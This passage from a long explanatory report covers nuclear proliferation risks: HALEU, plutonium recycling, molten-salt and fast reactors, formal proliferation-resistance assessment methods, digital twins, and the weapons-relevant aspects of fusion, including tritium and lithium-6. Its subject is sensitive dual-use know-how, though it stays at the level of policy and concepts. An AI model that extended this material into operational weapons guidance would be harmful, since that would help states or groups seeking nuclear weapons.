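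This objection weakens the case for a 10 to 12 percent limit but barely affects the case for better security, because guarding HALEU more closely costs money without ruling out any reactor design. The underlying question of how hard a HALEU weapon would be to make probably has no public answer. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, cites US national laboratory reports that describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible, a description both sides can accept.

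### The missing study and the new security rule

Everyone in the dispute accepted that the government should reexamine the issue. In a reply published in January 2025, NNSA head Jill Hruby wrote that the agency was "finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report" (NNSA, 2025). She took no position on the proposed limit. She wrote that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of its fuel. She added that the NNSA and its laboratories had regularly evaluated HALEU, mostly in classified reports.

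Hruby left office that month when the administration changed. IPFM reported at the time that the study would probably go ahead, but nearly two years later there is no public sign of it. The National Academies scheduled a separate project for 2026, a webinar called *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, on how AI might help designers think about safeguards earlier. The NNSA may have dropped the HALEU study or may be pursuing the question in secret. Either way, companies are settling their designs without the public guidance that Kemp's group said they urgently needed.

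In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed new security requirements for Category II material in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The existing requirements date from 1979. After September 2001 the NRC ordered extra protection at fuel plants holding Category I and Category III material, but it never wrote equivalent measures for Category II because no fuel plant held such material then. HALEU fuel plants would hold Category II material, so the extra measures would not cover them.

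The proposal would require operators to detect a theft promptly, where the current standard is early detection. They would also have to study the weak points of their own sites and delay anyone trying to remove material in bulk. Companies with approved security plans could keep them. Lyman's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposed most of the wider rule, which would loosen security at power reactors, but in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) it welcomed this part as a "bright spot". The proposal still would not require the Category I protection that Lyman wants for large stocks.

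Better guards also protect only against theft. They cannot stop a government from taking fuel out of its own reactor, and the NRC has no authority over reactors abroad.

### Recycled fuel and the problem of counting it

Plutonium fuel raises older worries. A fast reactor produces spare neutrons, which designers can use to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. A reactor that makes more fissile material this way than it consumes is called a breeder. Breeding is worthwhile only if somebody recovers the plutonium, so a breeder programme needs a reprocessing plant, whereas the owner of an ordinary reactor can store the used fuel. Some fast reactors, however, would run on HALEU and never recycle their fuel.

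Engineers once expected breeder reactors to take over because they thought uranium would run short. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and interest faded, although Cosgrove and Read note that fast reactors might also shorten the life of some nuclear waste. China has kept building breeders. Its second CFR-600, on the coast of Fujian province, probably began trial operation in the autumn of 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*. There has been no official announcement. Thermal images from October are consistent with the reactor running, but the two units share a cooling-water outlet, so outsiders cannot tell from the warm water alone which one is on.

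Ordinary reactor fuel is fairly easy for inspectors to track because it comes in large sealed assemblies with serial numbers, which they can count and watch with cameras. At a reprocessing plant, workers cut up the fuel and dissolve it. Inspectors then have to measure liquids and powders, and every measurement has some error. A big plant handles so much plutonium that even a small percentage error can, over a year, exceed the amount inspectors most want to detect.

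Japan's Tokai plant shows that plutonium measurements and records can differ without any wrongdoing. In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that, over about 25 years, the plant had measured roughly 200 kilograms less plutonium than its records predicted. Officials later attributed most of the gap to poor estimates of the plutonium in the incoming fuel and to plutonium that left with the waste. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diverting any. But accounting alone could not have settled the matter quickly, which is why inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras, seals, frequent checks and their own instruments inside the process.

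Some molten-salt reactors would bring a similar difficulty into the power station. Their fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt that circulates through the core, so there are no assemblies to count. Operators may add fresh fuel while the reactor runs, and in some versions they would also clean the salt continuously, which would require a chemical plant next to the reactor. The amount of each material changes constantly as the reactor consumes some isotopes and creates others. Inspectors would need measurements of a moving, intensely radioactive liquid, with which they have little experience at commercial scale. Other molten-salt designs use solid fuel and only cool it with the salt, which avoids most of the problem.

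### India's 1974 test

India was the case that shaped policy on recycled fuel. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. It also built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Mumbai, which began operating in the mid-1960s. The plant had a civilian justification, since Indian planners wanted plutonium to start a future fleet of breeder reactors.

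In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promises. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation. The main supplier countries began meeting to agree on common export rules, and their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the United States, President Ford and then President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing, partly in the hope that other countries would follow. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then reprocessing looked uneconomic and no American company went ahead.

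India produced its plutonium in a research reactor it had promised to use peacefully, with no international inspectors to check. A supplier today would insist on IAEA safeguards, so the case is weak evidence about inspected power reactors. It is much stronger evidence about reprocessing, because once India had a plant that could separate plutonium and a respectable reason to run it, the remaining barrier to a weapon was its own government's decision.

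### American policy turns back to plutonium

The United States is now more favourable to recycling than at any time since the 1970s. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a streamlined licensing process for reprocessing plants. The process would fall under Part 70, the existing rules on enriched uranium and plutonium, according to Exchange Monitor's *NRC to make ‘sweeping changes’ to nuclear fuel licensing*. The American Physical Society's failed petition on proliferation assessments also covered reprocessing plants.

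The government also wants to use surplus plutonium from the weapons programme, which it had planned to dilute and bury in New Mexico. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) covers the halt to that plan and the alternative of turning the plutonium into reactor fuel. The American Nuclear Society supports a change of course, arguing that burying the plutonium stopped being urgent when a disposal agreement with Russia broke down, and that the plutonium could replace scarce HALEU while companies develop reactors for recycled fuel.

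Kovac reported in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (2026) that other experts consider it risky to give such material to start-ups. The United States also lacks the mixed-oxide reactors that can burn it. Since the country already has nuclear weapons, the domestic danger is theft. The diplomatic harm could be greater. For decades, Washington has discouraged other governments from separating plutonium, and South Korea has long sought American consent to reprocess. Withholding that consent becomes harder to defend if American start-ups use plutonium as fuel.

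Another part of the US government, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is trying to reduce the amount of plutonium that new reactors make. It has helped ten US companies build security and safeguards into their designs, and it now also offers help with proliferation resistance, which specialists have tried to score formally. One option is to adjust a reactor's core so that it produces less plutonium without losing performance.

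### Are the risks of exporting reactors overstated?

Supporters of nuclear exports think the proliferation danger is exaggerated. The Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank that works on energy for developing countries, points out in *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) that more than 30 countries have nuclear power plants and only nine have nuclear weapons. Governments that wanted weapons have mostly built dedicated military programmes. A country new to nuclear power would usually import its fuel under safeguards, and Russian and Chinese vendors have commercial reasons not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology.

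The memo also describes a scenario in which the armed group Boko Haram seizes a small reactor in Nigeria. The reactor would shut down automatically, and anyone who opened the core without specialised equipment would receive a fatal dose of radiation. Even if the group obtained the fuel, it would have no way to process it.

The historical record is evidence against treating every reactor sale as a step towards a bomb, but the argument is weaker for the new fuels. Energy for Growth Hub assumes that anyone holding HALEU would still have to enrich it to about 90 percent for a bomb, which Kemp and colleagues dispute. Fresh uranium fuel is also not protected by radiation the way used fuel is. Energy for Growth Hub says that the world caught past violations immediately, but inspectors missed Iraq's programme before 1991, and South Korea's laser experiments stayed hidden for about four years. In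 its memo, it concedes that nobody can guarantee how small reactors will fare in unstable countries, because none has yet operated in one.

### Reactor advances and fuel-cycle advances

Many improvements to nuclear power have no bearing on these disputes. Builders could pour concrete faster, weld more parts in factories or make pumps that last longer. Engineers could predict more accurately how a core cools after an accident and drop safety margins that prove unnecessary. These changes could make a conventional reactor cheaper or safer without altering its fuel or the used fuel it produces, so a government that wanted a weapon would still need an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

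Changes to the fuel cycle are different because they affect the material itself. They may raise its enrichment, separate its plutonium, make it harder for inspectors to count, or spread it across more sites. Cheaper reprocessing is the clearest example, since India needed reprocessing to obtain plutonium for a nuclear explosive. But a fuel-cycle change can also reduce the risk. If small reactors could run well on uranium enriched to less than 10 percent, most of the argument over HALEU would disappear.

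The two kinds of advance sometimes overlap. A core that lasts for the reactor's whole life removes the need to handle fuel on site, but it may need HALEU to last that long. A cheaper way to build fast reactors is a construction advance, but its main effect could be to increase the amount of HALEU or plutonium in circulation. Cheaper conventional reactors would also leave more countries with used fuel and trained nuclear engineers, although safeguards already cover such reactors.

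Helping with a containment building or an accident analysis for a conventional reactor would add very little to anyone's weapons capability. Questions about the core are harder to judge because the same calculation can search for the arrangement that produces the least plutonium or the most, depending on what the user asks for.

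## Measuring how easily a nuclear system could be misused

A reactor core that makes less plutonium does little to prevent misuse if the rest of the plant makes the plutonium easy to take. Analysts therefore compare whole designs by their proliferation resistance, meaning the features of a nuclear energy system that impede misuse by its host state. They try to do this before the plant is built, while designers can still change it. Some of these features are intrinsic, such as the form of the fuel. Others, such as inspections, are extrinsic, and a government can remove them.

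One of the most developed methods comes from the Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that work together on six types of advanced reactor. Its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) describes the method and explains why its aims are modest. Two large studies that began in the 1970s, one run by the IAEA and one by the US Energy Department, looked for fuel cycles with less proliferation risk and concluded that no technical arrangement could stop a state determined to have a weapon. Analysts can still assess which systems would be harder to misuse.

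### Threats, response and outcomes

Analysts using the Generation IV method first define the threat by describing the host state's abilities and aims and choosing a strategy for it. The state might secretly divert declared material, secretly misuse a declared facility, break openly with its obligations, or copy the technology in a hidden plant. The analysts don't estimate how likely the state is to try any of these. Every result assumes that it does, so two countries with the same abilities would get the same result even if only one had any interest in weapons.

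To describe how the system would respond, the analysts next divide it into parts, such as a fuel store or a transport link, and list the material, equipment and processes in each part that a state could misuse. They then trace the sequences of actions the state might take and estimate six measures for each sequence.

| Measure | What analysts estimate |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | The skill and handling ability the state would need |
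| Cost | The money and staff it would need |
| Time | The shortest time in which it could finish |
| Material type | How useful the material would be in a weapon |
| Detection probability | The chance that inspectors would notice at some stage |
| Detection resource efficiency | How far inspectors' effort goes, for example the electricity capacity covered per day of inspection |

The estimated chance of detecting misuse can depend heavily on whether the chances of noticing each step are independent. If inspectors have independent chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ of noticing three separate steps, their chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). With a 30 percent chance at each step, the total is about 66 percent. But if one failure would make inspectors miss all three steps, the total stays at 30 percent. A government that shuts inspectors out, as Iran has at most of its sites,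 lowers all the chances together.

The working group acknowledges that the efficiency measure has a different weakness. A pebble-bed reactor runs on a very large number of small fuel balls, which take inspectors a long time to account for. The design therefore does badly on efficiency, even though having to collect so many balls may be what makes it hard to misuse.

### The sodium fast reactor study

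To test the method, the working group invented a nuclear site with four medium-sized fast reactors cooled by liquid sodium, a store for used fuel, and a plant to reprocess that fuel into new fuel. Having fast reactors and reprocessing on one site gave the analysts many misuse concerns to examine. In the basic design, the site would take in used fuel from ordinary reactors and burn up the plutonium and similar heavy elements in it.

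The work began in 2004 and grew into a study of the full site in 2007 and 2008. *Applying the PR&PP Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of A Misuse Scenario*, a 2009 conference paper, lists the threats the group considered: secret diversion, secret misuse, an open break with the state's commitments and, separately, theft. The group also defined four variations on the design. The first was a small change, the second burned its fuel more deeply, the third made enough fissile material to sustain itself, and the fourth was a breeder. For the misuse threat, analysts rated the basic design and then asked what would change under the first two variations.

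Cojazzi, Renda and colleagues (2012), in *Applying the GIF PR&PP Methodology for a Qualitative Analysis*, report that a qualitative analysis using the method produced results other people could trace and useful feedback for designers. A later summary by van der Ende, Cipiti and colleagues, *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PR&PP) Evaluation Methodology*, adds that the method could detect small differences between designs. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the differences were between estimates for an imaginary site, with no actual cases of misuse to check them against.

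With reasonable assumptions about the design, analysts in the study could list all the attractive targets on the site. Van der Ende and colleagues say that listing every possible route to those targets was impractical, so the analysts used a representative set. A system is only as resistant as its weakest route. The weakest route analysts have found therefore sets only an upper limit on the system's resistance, because a state with years to think about the problem might find a weaker one.

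### Why the result is a profile

The working group uses four unnamed cases to show how to report a comparison. Each case is rated from very low (VL) to very high (VH). A higher rating means more resistance, and a range of ratings shows uncertainty.

| Case | Difficulty | Cost | Time | Material | Detection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | VL | VL | VL | VL | L |
| 2 | L | VL | L | VL | VL–L | L |
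| 3 | VL | L | H–VH | M | M–H | L–H |
| 4 | VL | L | L–M | M–H | H–VH | M–H |

Case 1 rates no higher than case 2 on any measure, so analysts can call it the less resistant of the two without making a value judgment. Cases 3 and 4 are harder to rank because case 3 would take the state longer, but inspectors would be more likely to detect case 4.

A single score would hide that choice in its weights. Suppose somebody converted the ratings to a 1-to-5 scale, used the midpoint of each range, and looked only at time and detection. Case 3 would get 4.5 for time and 3.5 for detection, and case 4 would get 2.5 and 4.5. With equal weights, case 3 averages 4.0 and case 4 averages 3.5, so case 4 looks easier for the state. If detection counts three times as much as time, the averages become 3.75 and 4.0, and case 3 looks easier.

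The right way to weight the six measures depends on the state's aims. A government that hoped to stay hidden for years would care most about detection, while one that had decided on breakout would care more about time. The Generation IV International Forum leaves the measures separate because it says weighting them requires "very strong and potentially inaccurate assumptions" about what the state wants. It also cautions that the ratings are relative, so "high" means only high compared with the other cases in the table.

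### Checking a system against requirements

The IAEA has its own method, called INPRO after the International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles, which it launched in 2000. INPRO derives requirements from a few basic principles. Each requirement has indicators, each with an acceptance limit. An assessor compares the system with these limits to judge whether it meets the requirements. The project assesses economics, safety and waste in the same way.

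This suits a government that is buying its first reactor and wants to know whether the design is good enough. It is less useful for choosing between two designs that both pass, where the Generation IV ratings might show a difference. It also requires experts to agree on the limits, and according to INPRO's own guidance, its consultants had not agreed on some of the scales and limits for proliferation resistance. The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), a review from the US National Academies, left INPRO out of its detailed evaluation.

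A joint effort to bring the two methods together began in February 2012, and its results appeared in the IAEA's *INPRO collaborative project* (2021).

### Safeguards by design

Both methods are meant to influence designers. Planning for inspectors from the start is called safeguards by design. For example, a designer can limit the number of routes by which material leaves a room, or give inspectors a clear view of equipment while it runs. These choices cost little during design, but in a finished nuclear plant, drilling one hole through a wall for an IAEA camera could cost more than $100,000, according to the NNSA.

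The agency also reports that one American company saved millions of dollars by moving some systems outside the secure part of its planned facility, and that another found a way to employ fewer full-time security staff. Those savings come from better protection against theft and sabotage, which the Generation IV group assesses separately as physical protection. These examples show that early advice can change a design, though the NNSA is describing its own service and has an incentive to choose favorable examples.

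### What the National Academies found

The Energy Department and the NNSA requested the 2013 review. Its committee examined six methods, including the Generation IV one. It thought the general approach was sound but was much less satisfied with how analysts carried it out.

The ratings are expert opinions, but they can look like measurements once analysts combine them into a table. None of the six methods recorded how the experts were chosen. Some collected their views by questionnaire, which the committee disliked because experts who meet have to explain their reasons and can correct each other. The 2011 version of the Generation IV method added advice on consulting experts, but the committee considered the advice insufficient. Even physical quantities involve judgment. For instance, intense radiation helps to protect used fuel, but the National Research Council cites two proposals for the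 radiation level at which fuel counts as self-protecting, and one is five times the other.

The committee also found that analysts rarely tested how much their results would change under different assumptions. One of the biggest assumptions is which country will own the reactor. Studies used a generic country, such as a technically competent treaty member without nuclear weapons, because nobody knows who will own a reactor that is 20 or 30 years away. A country with fewer engineers would find the same plant harder to misuse. The results also depend on the layout of a building that does not yet exist, so any assessment is valid only for a limited time.

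The National Research Council insists on separating proliferation resistance from proliferation risk. Risk also includes the chance that a particular government will try to misuse a nuclear system, and the consequences if it succeeds. Researchers have modeled governments' motives, but the council's committee found no evidence that the models worked in practice. There have been few cases to learn from, and the governments involved kept most of the details secret.

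Officials had rarely used the methods. The committee asked for examples of assessments that had played a part in US decisions and received two, both using the Generation IV method. One compared fuel cycles for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, an American initiative on recycling used fuel. It named no preferred option because each had different risks and benefits, but a draft environmental statement that the Energy Department prepared at the same time named recycling as the preferred option.

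The other example, which had more effect, began when South Korea sought American consent to treat used fuel by pyroprocessing, a form of recycling that the United States had earlier decided not to count as reprocessing. A newer assessment compared pyroprocessing and conventional reprocessing with not recycling at all, and found almost no difference in proliferation resistance between the two recycling methods. The United States used this finding to help justify changing its policy. South Korea disputed the change, and the two countries began a ten-year joint study.

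Officials gave several reasons for not using the methods. They didn't want to rely on a single combined number, they worried that a formal result would limit their choices, and they feared that people would read "resistant" as "proof". The first reason fits poorly with the Generation IV method, which was designed to avoid a single number. The committee's more damaging observation was that the methods had not revealed any important problem that specialists didn't already know about. If a long assessment only confirms that enrichment and reprocessing are the weak points, an official can reasonably skip it.

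Officials preferred to assemble a team of experts for each decision. The National Research Council accepted that such teams can have the same faults as the formal methods, but they are at least openly giving opinions. It advised against a new research programme on the formal methods and instead wanted the two agencies to agree on a short set of questions about whether a proposed fuel cycle would be significantly better or worse than using fuel once and storing it.

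### The reply from the method's developers

The method's developers see designers as its most important users. *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology Applied to Gen IV* (2018) describes a trade-off between how precisely a design can be assessed and how easily it can be changed. When the working group first reviewed the six reactor types, in a report published in 2011, the designs had so little detail that it could judge them only roughly, but designers could still change them. By the second review, the designs were more detailed but harder to change. A rough assessment early in the design process may therefore be more useful than a precise one later.

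The committee partly agreed, since it thought the methods could show where safeguards would do the most good. van der Ende and colleagues list independent studies that have used the Generation IV method on real designs, including Belgium's MYRRHA reactor and a molten-salt fast reactor, but they do not name a plant that was built differently as a result. They also describe how Moltex, a company that wants to recycle used fuel in Canada, assessed its own concept to argue that inspectors could safeguard it. A company has a strong interest in the outcome of such an assessment, and that interest could influence ratings that depend on judgment.

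### Digital twins

Software could replace some of that judgment with calculation. Idaho National Laboratory is developing digital twins, virtual copies of reactors that combine simulation, machine learning and nearly live data. It built its first in 2023, with Idaho State University, for a five-watt research reactor. According to the NNSA, by 2026 the team was working towards a five-megawatt prototype and adding a digital twin to an American company's design for a reactor at the laboratory.

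During design, engineers can use the digital twin to look for ways someone might remove nuclear material, and place sensors accordingly. Once the reactor is running, the software looks for unusual readings that might indicate misuse. Analysts could also simulate many cases of misuse and count how often the sensors detect them, which would be a better basis for the detection measure than experts' ratings of "medium" or "high". But the NNSA gives no figures for missed cases or false alarms, and the count would cover only the kinds of misuse that analysts thought to simulate.

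A digital twin cannot predict whether a government will want a weapon, so the assessment still depends on an assumed state. The twin could also help a host state cheat by showing it where a plant's monitoring has gaps. The National Academies included both the hoped-for benefits of AI in such sensitive work and the risks of relying on it in the programme for their October 2026 webinar.

### Could analysts rate a piece of knowledge?

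Difficulty, cost and time, the measures used to rate nuclear systems, also work fairly well for an answerer's answers, provided that analysts rate the change an answer makes. They could estimate how long a project would take a given state without the answer and then with it. If an enrichment plant would take ten years without the answer and eight with it, the answer saves that state two years. The same answer would be of little use to a state that already has a good plant.

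The other measures are poorly suited to assessing an answer. An answer contains no nuclear material, so analysts could ask only whether it would help a state obtain a more useful material. Inspectors cannot detect that somebody has read and understood something. They might detect what the reader goes on to build, but they would then be assessing a plant again rather than the answer.

There is also no obvious way to set the scope of an assessment of answers. Analysts struggle to choose a realistic host state even for a reactor, which stands in one country and handles known materials. An answer can reach any country, so they would have to consider every possible reader. Readers can also combine answers. An answer that saves a state a month on its own may save it five years once another answer has removed a different obstacle, so analysts can't rate answers separately and add up the results.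 Unlike a badly designed plant, which engineers can retrofit at some expense, an answer can't be corrected after people have read it.

Rating an answer might itself be hazardous, because anyone who rated its value to a weapons programme would have to work out how the programme could use it. A written justification for a high rating could do more harm than the answer. The Generation IV International Forum requires that only organisations able to protect secrets carry out evaluations that use or create sensitive information. It recommends broad ranked categories where possible, because they hide the details, and accepts that the conclusions will then be approximate.

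The committee's simpler idea of comparing each proposal with what already exists is easier to apply to answering questions. The comparison would be between what an answer makes possible and what the person asking could already do using textbooks, published research and colleagues. Someone would still have to decide who is asking, since a state laboratory can already do far more than a curious student.

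## Fusion power

Fusion plants would avoid the problems of enriched and recycled fuel because they would not run on uranium or plutonium. Fusion joins light nuclei rather than splitting heavy ones, as fission does. Most companies plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius, their nuclei fuse into helium and release a neutron, which carries about four-fifths of the energy.

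The neutron enters the blanket, a surrounding layer that contains lithium. Its energy becomes heat for generating electricity, and a lithium-6 nucleus can absorb the neutron and split into helium and tritium. The plant has to make its own tritium because almost none exists in nature. Each fusion uses one tritium nucleus and supplies one neutron, so the blanket must produce slightly more than one tritium nucleus per neutron to cover losses. Designers add lead or beryllium, which can give off two neutrons after absorbing one.

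Fusion needs no fissile material and involves no chain reaction. A plant might hold a little uranium in its instruments or its tritium-handling equipment, but Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, consider those amounts irrelevant to weapons. No commercial plant exists yet. The Congressional Research Service, in *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), says scientific and technological hurdles remain, while companies promise commercial-scale plants in the 2030s.

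### Three ways to misuse the neutrons

A commercial fusion plant would release around a billion times more neutrons per second than the strongest ordinary neutron generators. Neutrons can turn uranium-238 into plutonium, as they do in a fission reactor, or turn thorium into uranium-233, which is also fissile. A government could therefore misuse a fusion plant by exposing uranium or thorium to its neutrons.

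*Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Glaser and Goldston, 2012) examines whether a state could use fusion to produce weapon-usable material in a hidden plant, secretly in a declared plant, or openly after breaking its commitments.

Nobody could build a full-size fusion power station in secret. Even a small fusion device designed to produce neutrons would be hard to hide, because it would draw about 40 megawatts from the grid around the clock and need large buildings for its power and cooling equipment. It would probably also leak traces of tritium that outsiders could detect tens of kilometres away. A small secret centrifuge plant could run on less than an eightieth of that electricity, so a government trying to make weapons material in secret would have little reason to choose fusion.

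Secret misuse of a declared plant would be easier to carry out but also fairly easy to detect. The plant has no legitimate need for large amounts of uranium or thorium, so inspectors would mostly have to check whether any was present rather than measure how much. Glaser and Goldston call detection "straightforward" if the IAEA applies suitable safeguards. At a large reprocessing plant, by contrast, a measurement error of 1 percent could add up over a year to about ten times the amount of plutonium that inspectors most want to detect.

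In an open breakout, a state with a fusion plant would begin with no fissile material, whereas a fission reactor's used fuel already contains plutonium. Glaser and Goldston estimated that other governments would have one to two months to respond, mainly because the operator would first have to alter and restart the plant. Those governments could also stop production without attacking the reactor, by disabling the outlying electrical, cooling and refrigeration equipment it depends on, with little risk of spreading radioactive material.

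Glaser and Goldston conclude that fusion's risk can be much lower than fission's in all three cases, but only if designers allow for safeguards. Their conclusion excludes hybrid plants, which would surround a fusion device with uranium or thorium to produce extra energy or fuel. Those plants would have most of the risks of fission with reprocessing.

### Would other governments respond in time?

Ball's group at MIT, including R. Scott Kemp, who led the *Science* article on HALEU, reached a less reassuring conclusion. It simulated a compact fusion plant and found that a state that misused one could obtain enough fissile material for a weapon within weeks or months, a risk it calls "non-negligible."

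The two groups largely agree on the physics but differ over what other governments would do. Ball and colleagues note that the IAEA opened its formal investigation of Iran in the summer of 2002, but the first United Nations resolution finding Iran in noncompliance came in December 2006. A warning of one or two months is of little use if the response takes four years. They also fear that a military strike on a running fusion plant could release a great deal of radioactivity, which would leave only political options.

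Disabling the outlying equipment, as the Princeton researchers suggest, would avoid much of that danger. But a government would still have to decide within weeks to attack another country's power station. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, after more than two decades of dispute.

Ball's group also cites an estimate that about 70 percent of 32 countries that have considered nuclear weapons drew up plans to use their civilian nuclear infrastructure. This is good evidence that a government seeking weapons would at least consider using its fusion plants, but weaker evidence that it would choose them, since most weapons programmes ended up relying on dedicated facilities. The group goes too far in claiming that safeguards have never detected proliferation activities. Inspectors' samples from South Korea contained traces of secret plutonium work years before the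 government admitted to it.

Designers could slow the misuse of a fusion plant by using a blanket richer in lithium-6. In the MIT simulations, such a blanket produced fissile material much more slowly, which would give other governments longer to react. But lithium-6 is also useful in thermonuclear weapons, so this design would expand trade in another sensitive material. A supplier could also keep buyers dependent by exporting only plants that cannot make enough tritium for themselves. Ball and colleagues doubt that many countries would spend billions on those terms, and a rival supplier could offer better ones.

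### Watching a plant from outside

Both groups think inspectors with proper access would notice misuse. Glaser and Goldston have since worked with the physicist Patrick Huber on a method that requires less access. If an operator exposed uranium to fusion neutrons, some of the uranium nuclei would split, and the fragments would give off antineutrinos, which pass through almost anything, so the operator could not block them with shielding.

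In *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (2025), Glaser, Goldston and Huber simulated a one-tonne antineutrino detector 25 metres from a reactor. A normally running plant also emits antineutrinos, because neutrons make its materials radioactive, and cosmic rays add false signals. But the antineutrinos from fission had a distinctive range of energies and stood out clearly from both. In about 30 days, the detector could confirm plutonium production at a rate relevant to weapons. Huber told Physics World, in *Antineutrino detectors could spot signs that a fusion reactor is producing weapons-grade*, that such detectors could work around the clock and would not require inspectors to enter the reactor buildings.

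The result comes from a simplified model of a plant that nobody has built. Glaser and colleagues had to calculate the antineutrino emissions from uranium split by neutrons as energetic as those from fusion, because nobody has measured them. The detector would also have to be on or near the site, which would require the host government's permission. A government set on breakout could remove the detector, although doing so would itself be a warning.

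### Tritium and lithium-6

Tritium can increase the explosive yield of a fission weapon, and thermonuclear weapons can use lithium-6. Neither can replace fissile material, so they are valuable mainly to states that already have nuclear weapons or are close to having them.

Fusion would greatly increase the amount of tritium in civilian hands. *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations* (Lashanlo, 2026), a primer by an engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, puts the current stockpile below 30 kilograms. Canada's Candu reactors, the main civilian source, add about 2 kilograms a year. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn roughly 56 kilograms a year, nearly twice the stockpile. Tritium also decays at about 5 percent a year, so anyone who wants a lasting supply has to keep replenishing it.

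Ball's group expects fusion plants to make little more tritium than they need, so a large diversion would leave a plant short of fuel. Small diversions are more worrying. According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013), a state that already had nuclear weapons could benefit from an amount so small that inspectors would struggle to notice its loss. The report adds that a significant diversion, if detected, could reveal that a government was considering more advanced weapons.

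In the University of Manchester policy article *A new look at non-proliferation for fusion energy*, Hammoud and Khan (2026) point out that no internationally recognised system exists for tracking tritium on a commercial scale. Safeguards do not cover tritium, deuterium or lithium-6.

Lithium-6 is also scarce. It makes up less than a tenth of natural lithium, and fusion plants may need tonnes of it in enriched form. The United States stopped separating it in 1963 because the process released mercury into the environment. Lashanlo reports that only China and Russia now produce it, though researchers in Texas and Zurich published a mercury-free method in early 2025. The fission industry may also supply some lithium-6. The reactor company Kairos Power removes it from the lithium in its coolant because it would otherwise turn into tritium inside the reactor.

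A cheap, clean way to separate lithium isotopes would relieve a shortage, but it would work equally well for a government that wanted lithium-6 for weapons. An answer describing such a method could not easily help civilian users without also helping weapons programs. However, a country without fissile material would gain very little from the answer, so it would be less dangerous than a comparable answer about uranium.

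Some companies hope to avoid tritium fuel by fusing deuterium with helium-3. The main reaction releases no neutrons, although side reactions do. This fuel needs much higher temperatures, and helium-3 is exceptionally scarce on Earth, according to Chew and Ngo (2026) in *Is Fusion Energy Proliferation Resistant?*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Some helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, so tritium may remain in the supply chain even if it isn't used as fuel.

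### Inertial fusion and weapons science

Most fusion power designs, including those the Princeton and MIT groups studied, use magnets to hold a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in place. The plasma is far thinner than air. Better knowledge of how to keep it stable could help engineers build a power station but would be of little use to a weapons designer.

In inertial fusion, powerful pulses from lasers or other sources compress a tiny fuel pellet so fast that it burns before it can fly apart. For a few billionths of a second, the fuel is extremely hot and dense, and some of the physics is the same as in a thermonuclear weapon. The US weapons programme has paid for most American research on inertial fusion because the work yields information otherwise available only from nuclear tests.

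The US government classified all laser fusion research in 1964. By August 1974 it had declassified most of the work on pellets that lasers strike directly, and in December 1993 it declassified nearly all information about laboratory experiments. Some computer codes and pellet designs are still classified. At a 1975 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States declared that contained laser fusion did not count as a nuclear explosive device under the treaty, and no other member objected. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not prohibit the experiments.

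The National Research Council panel judged in 2013 that the proliferation risks of fusion power plants "are real but are likely to be controllable". It worried more about research facilities, because they are built to explore many physical questions and have more instruments than a power plant needs to do its one job. It was also more concerned about indirect drive, in which lasers heat a small container around the fuel pellet, than about direct drive, because the physics of indirect drive is closer to that of weapons. European programmes acted on a similar concern by keeping weapons codes out of their energy research.

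The panel stressed that knowing the physics is not the same as knowing how to design a weapon. It said that a country that has never tested a thermonuclear weapon cannot use any fusion facility to replace what others learned from testing. It expected the danger from indirect drive to fade as knowledge spread through the open literature. This is only partly reassuring, since a given facility would matter less because the knowledge would be available to everyone.

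When the panel wrote, no laboratory had achieved ignition, the point at which a pellet releases more energy than the lasers deliver to it. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore achieved it in December 2022, getting 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. By April 2025 its yield had reached 8.6 megajoules, about 2.4 kilowatt-hours. These figures leave out the much larger amount of electricity the lasers use.

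Ignition needed 192 lasers, in a building that could hold three American football fields, to burn a pellet about the size of a pencil eraser. This supports the panel's view that the equipment was too large, complex and energy-intensive for a laser fusion weapon to be a credible near-term concern. It does not settle whether new physics could ever allow a weapon without a fission stage.

Ignition has had a more immediate effect on countries that already have nuclear weapons. The Energy Department described ignition as an advance for both the weapons programme and clean energy. China is reportedly building a laser fusion facility about 50 percent larger than Livermore's.

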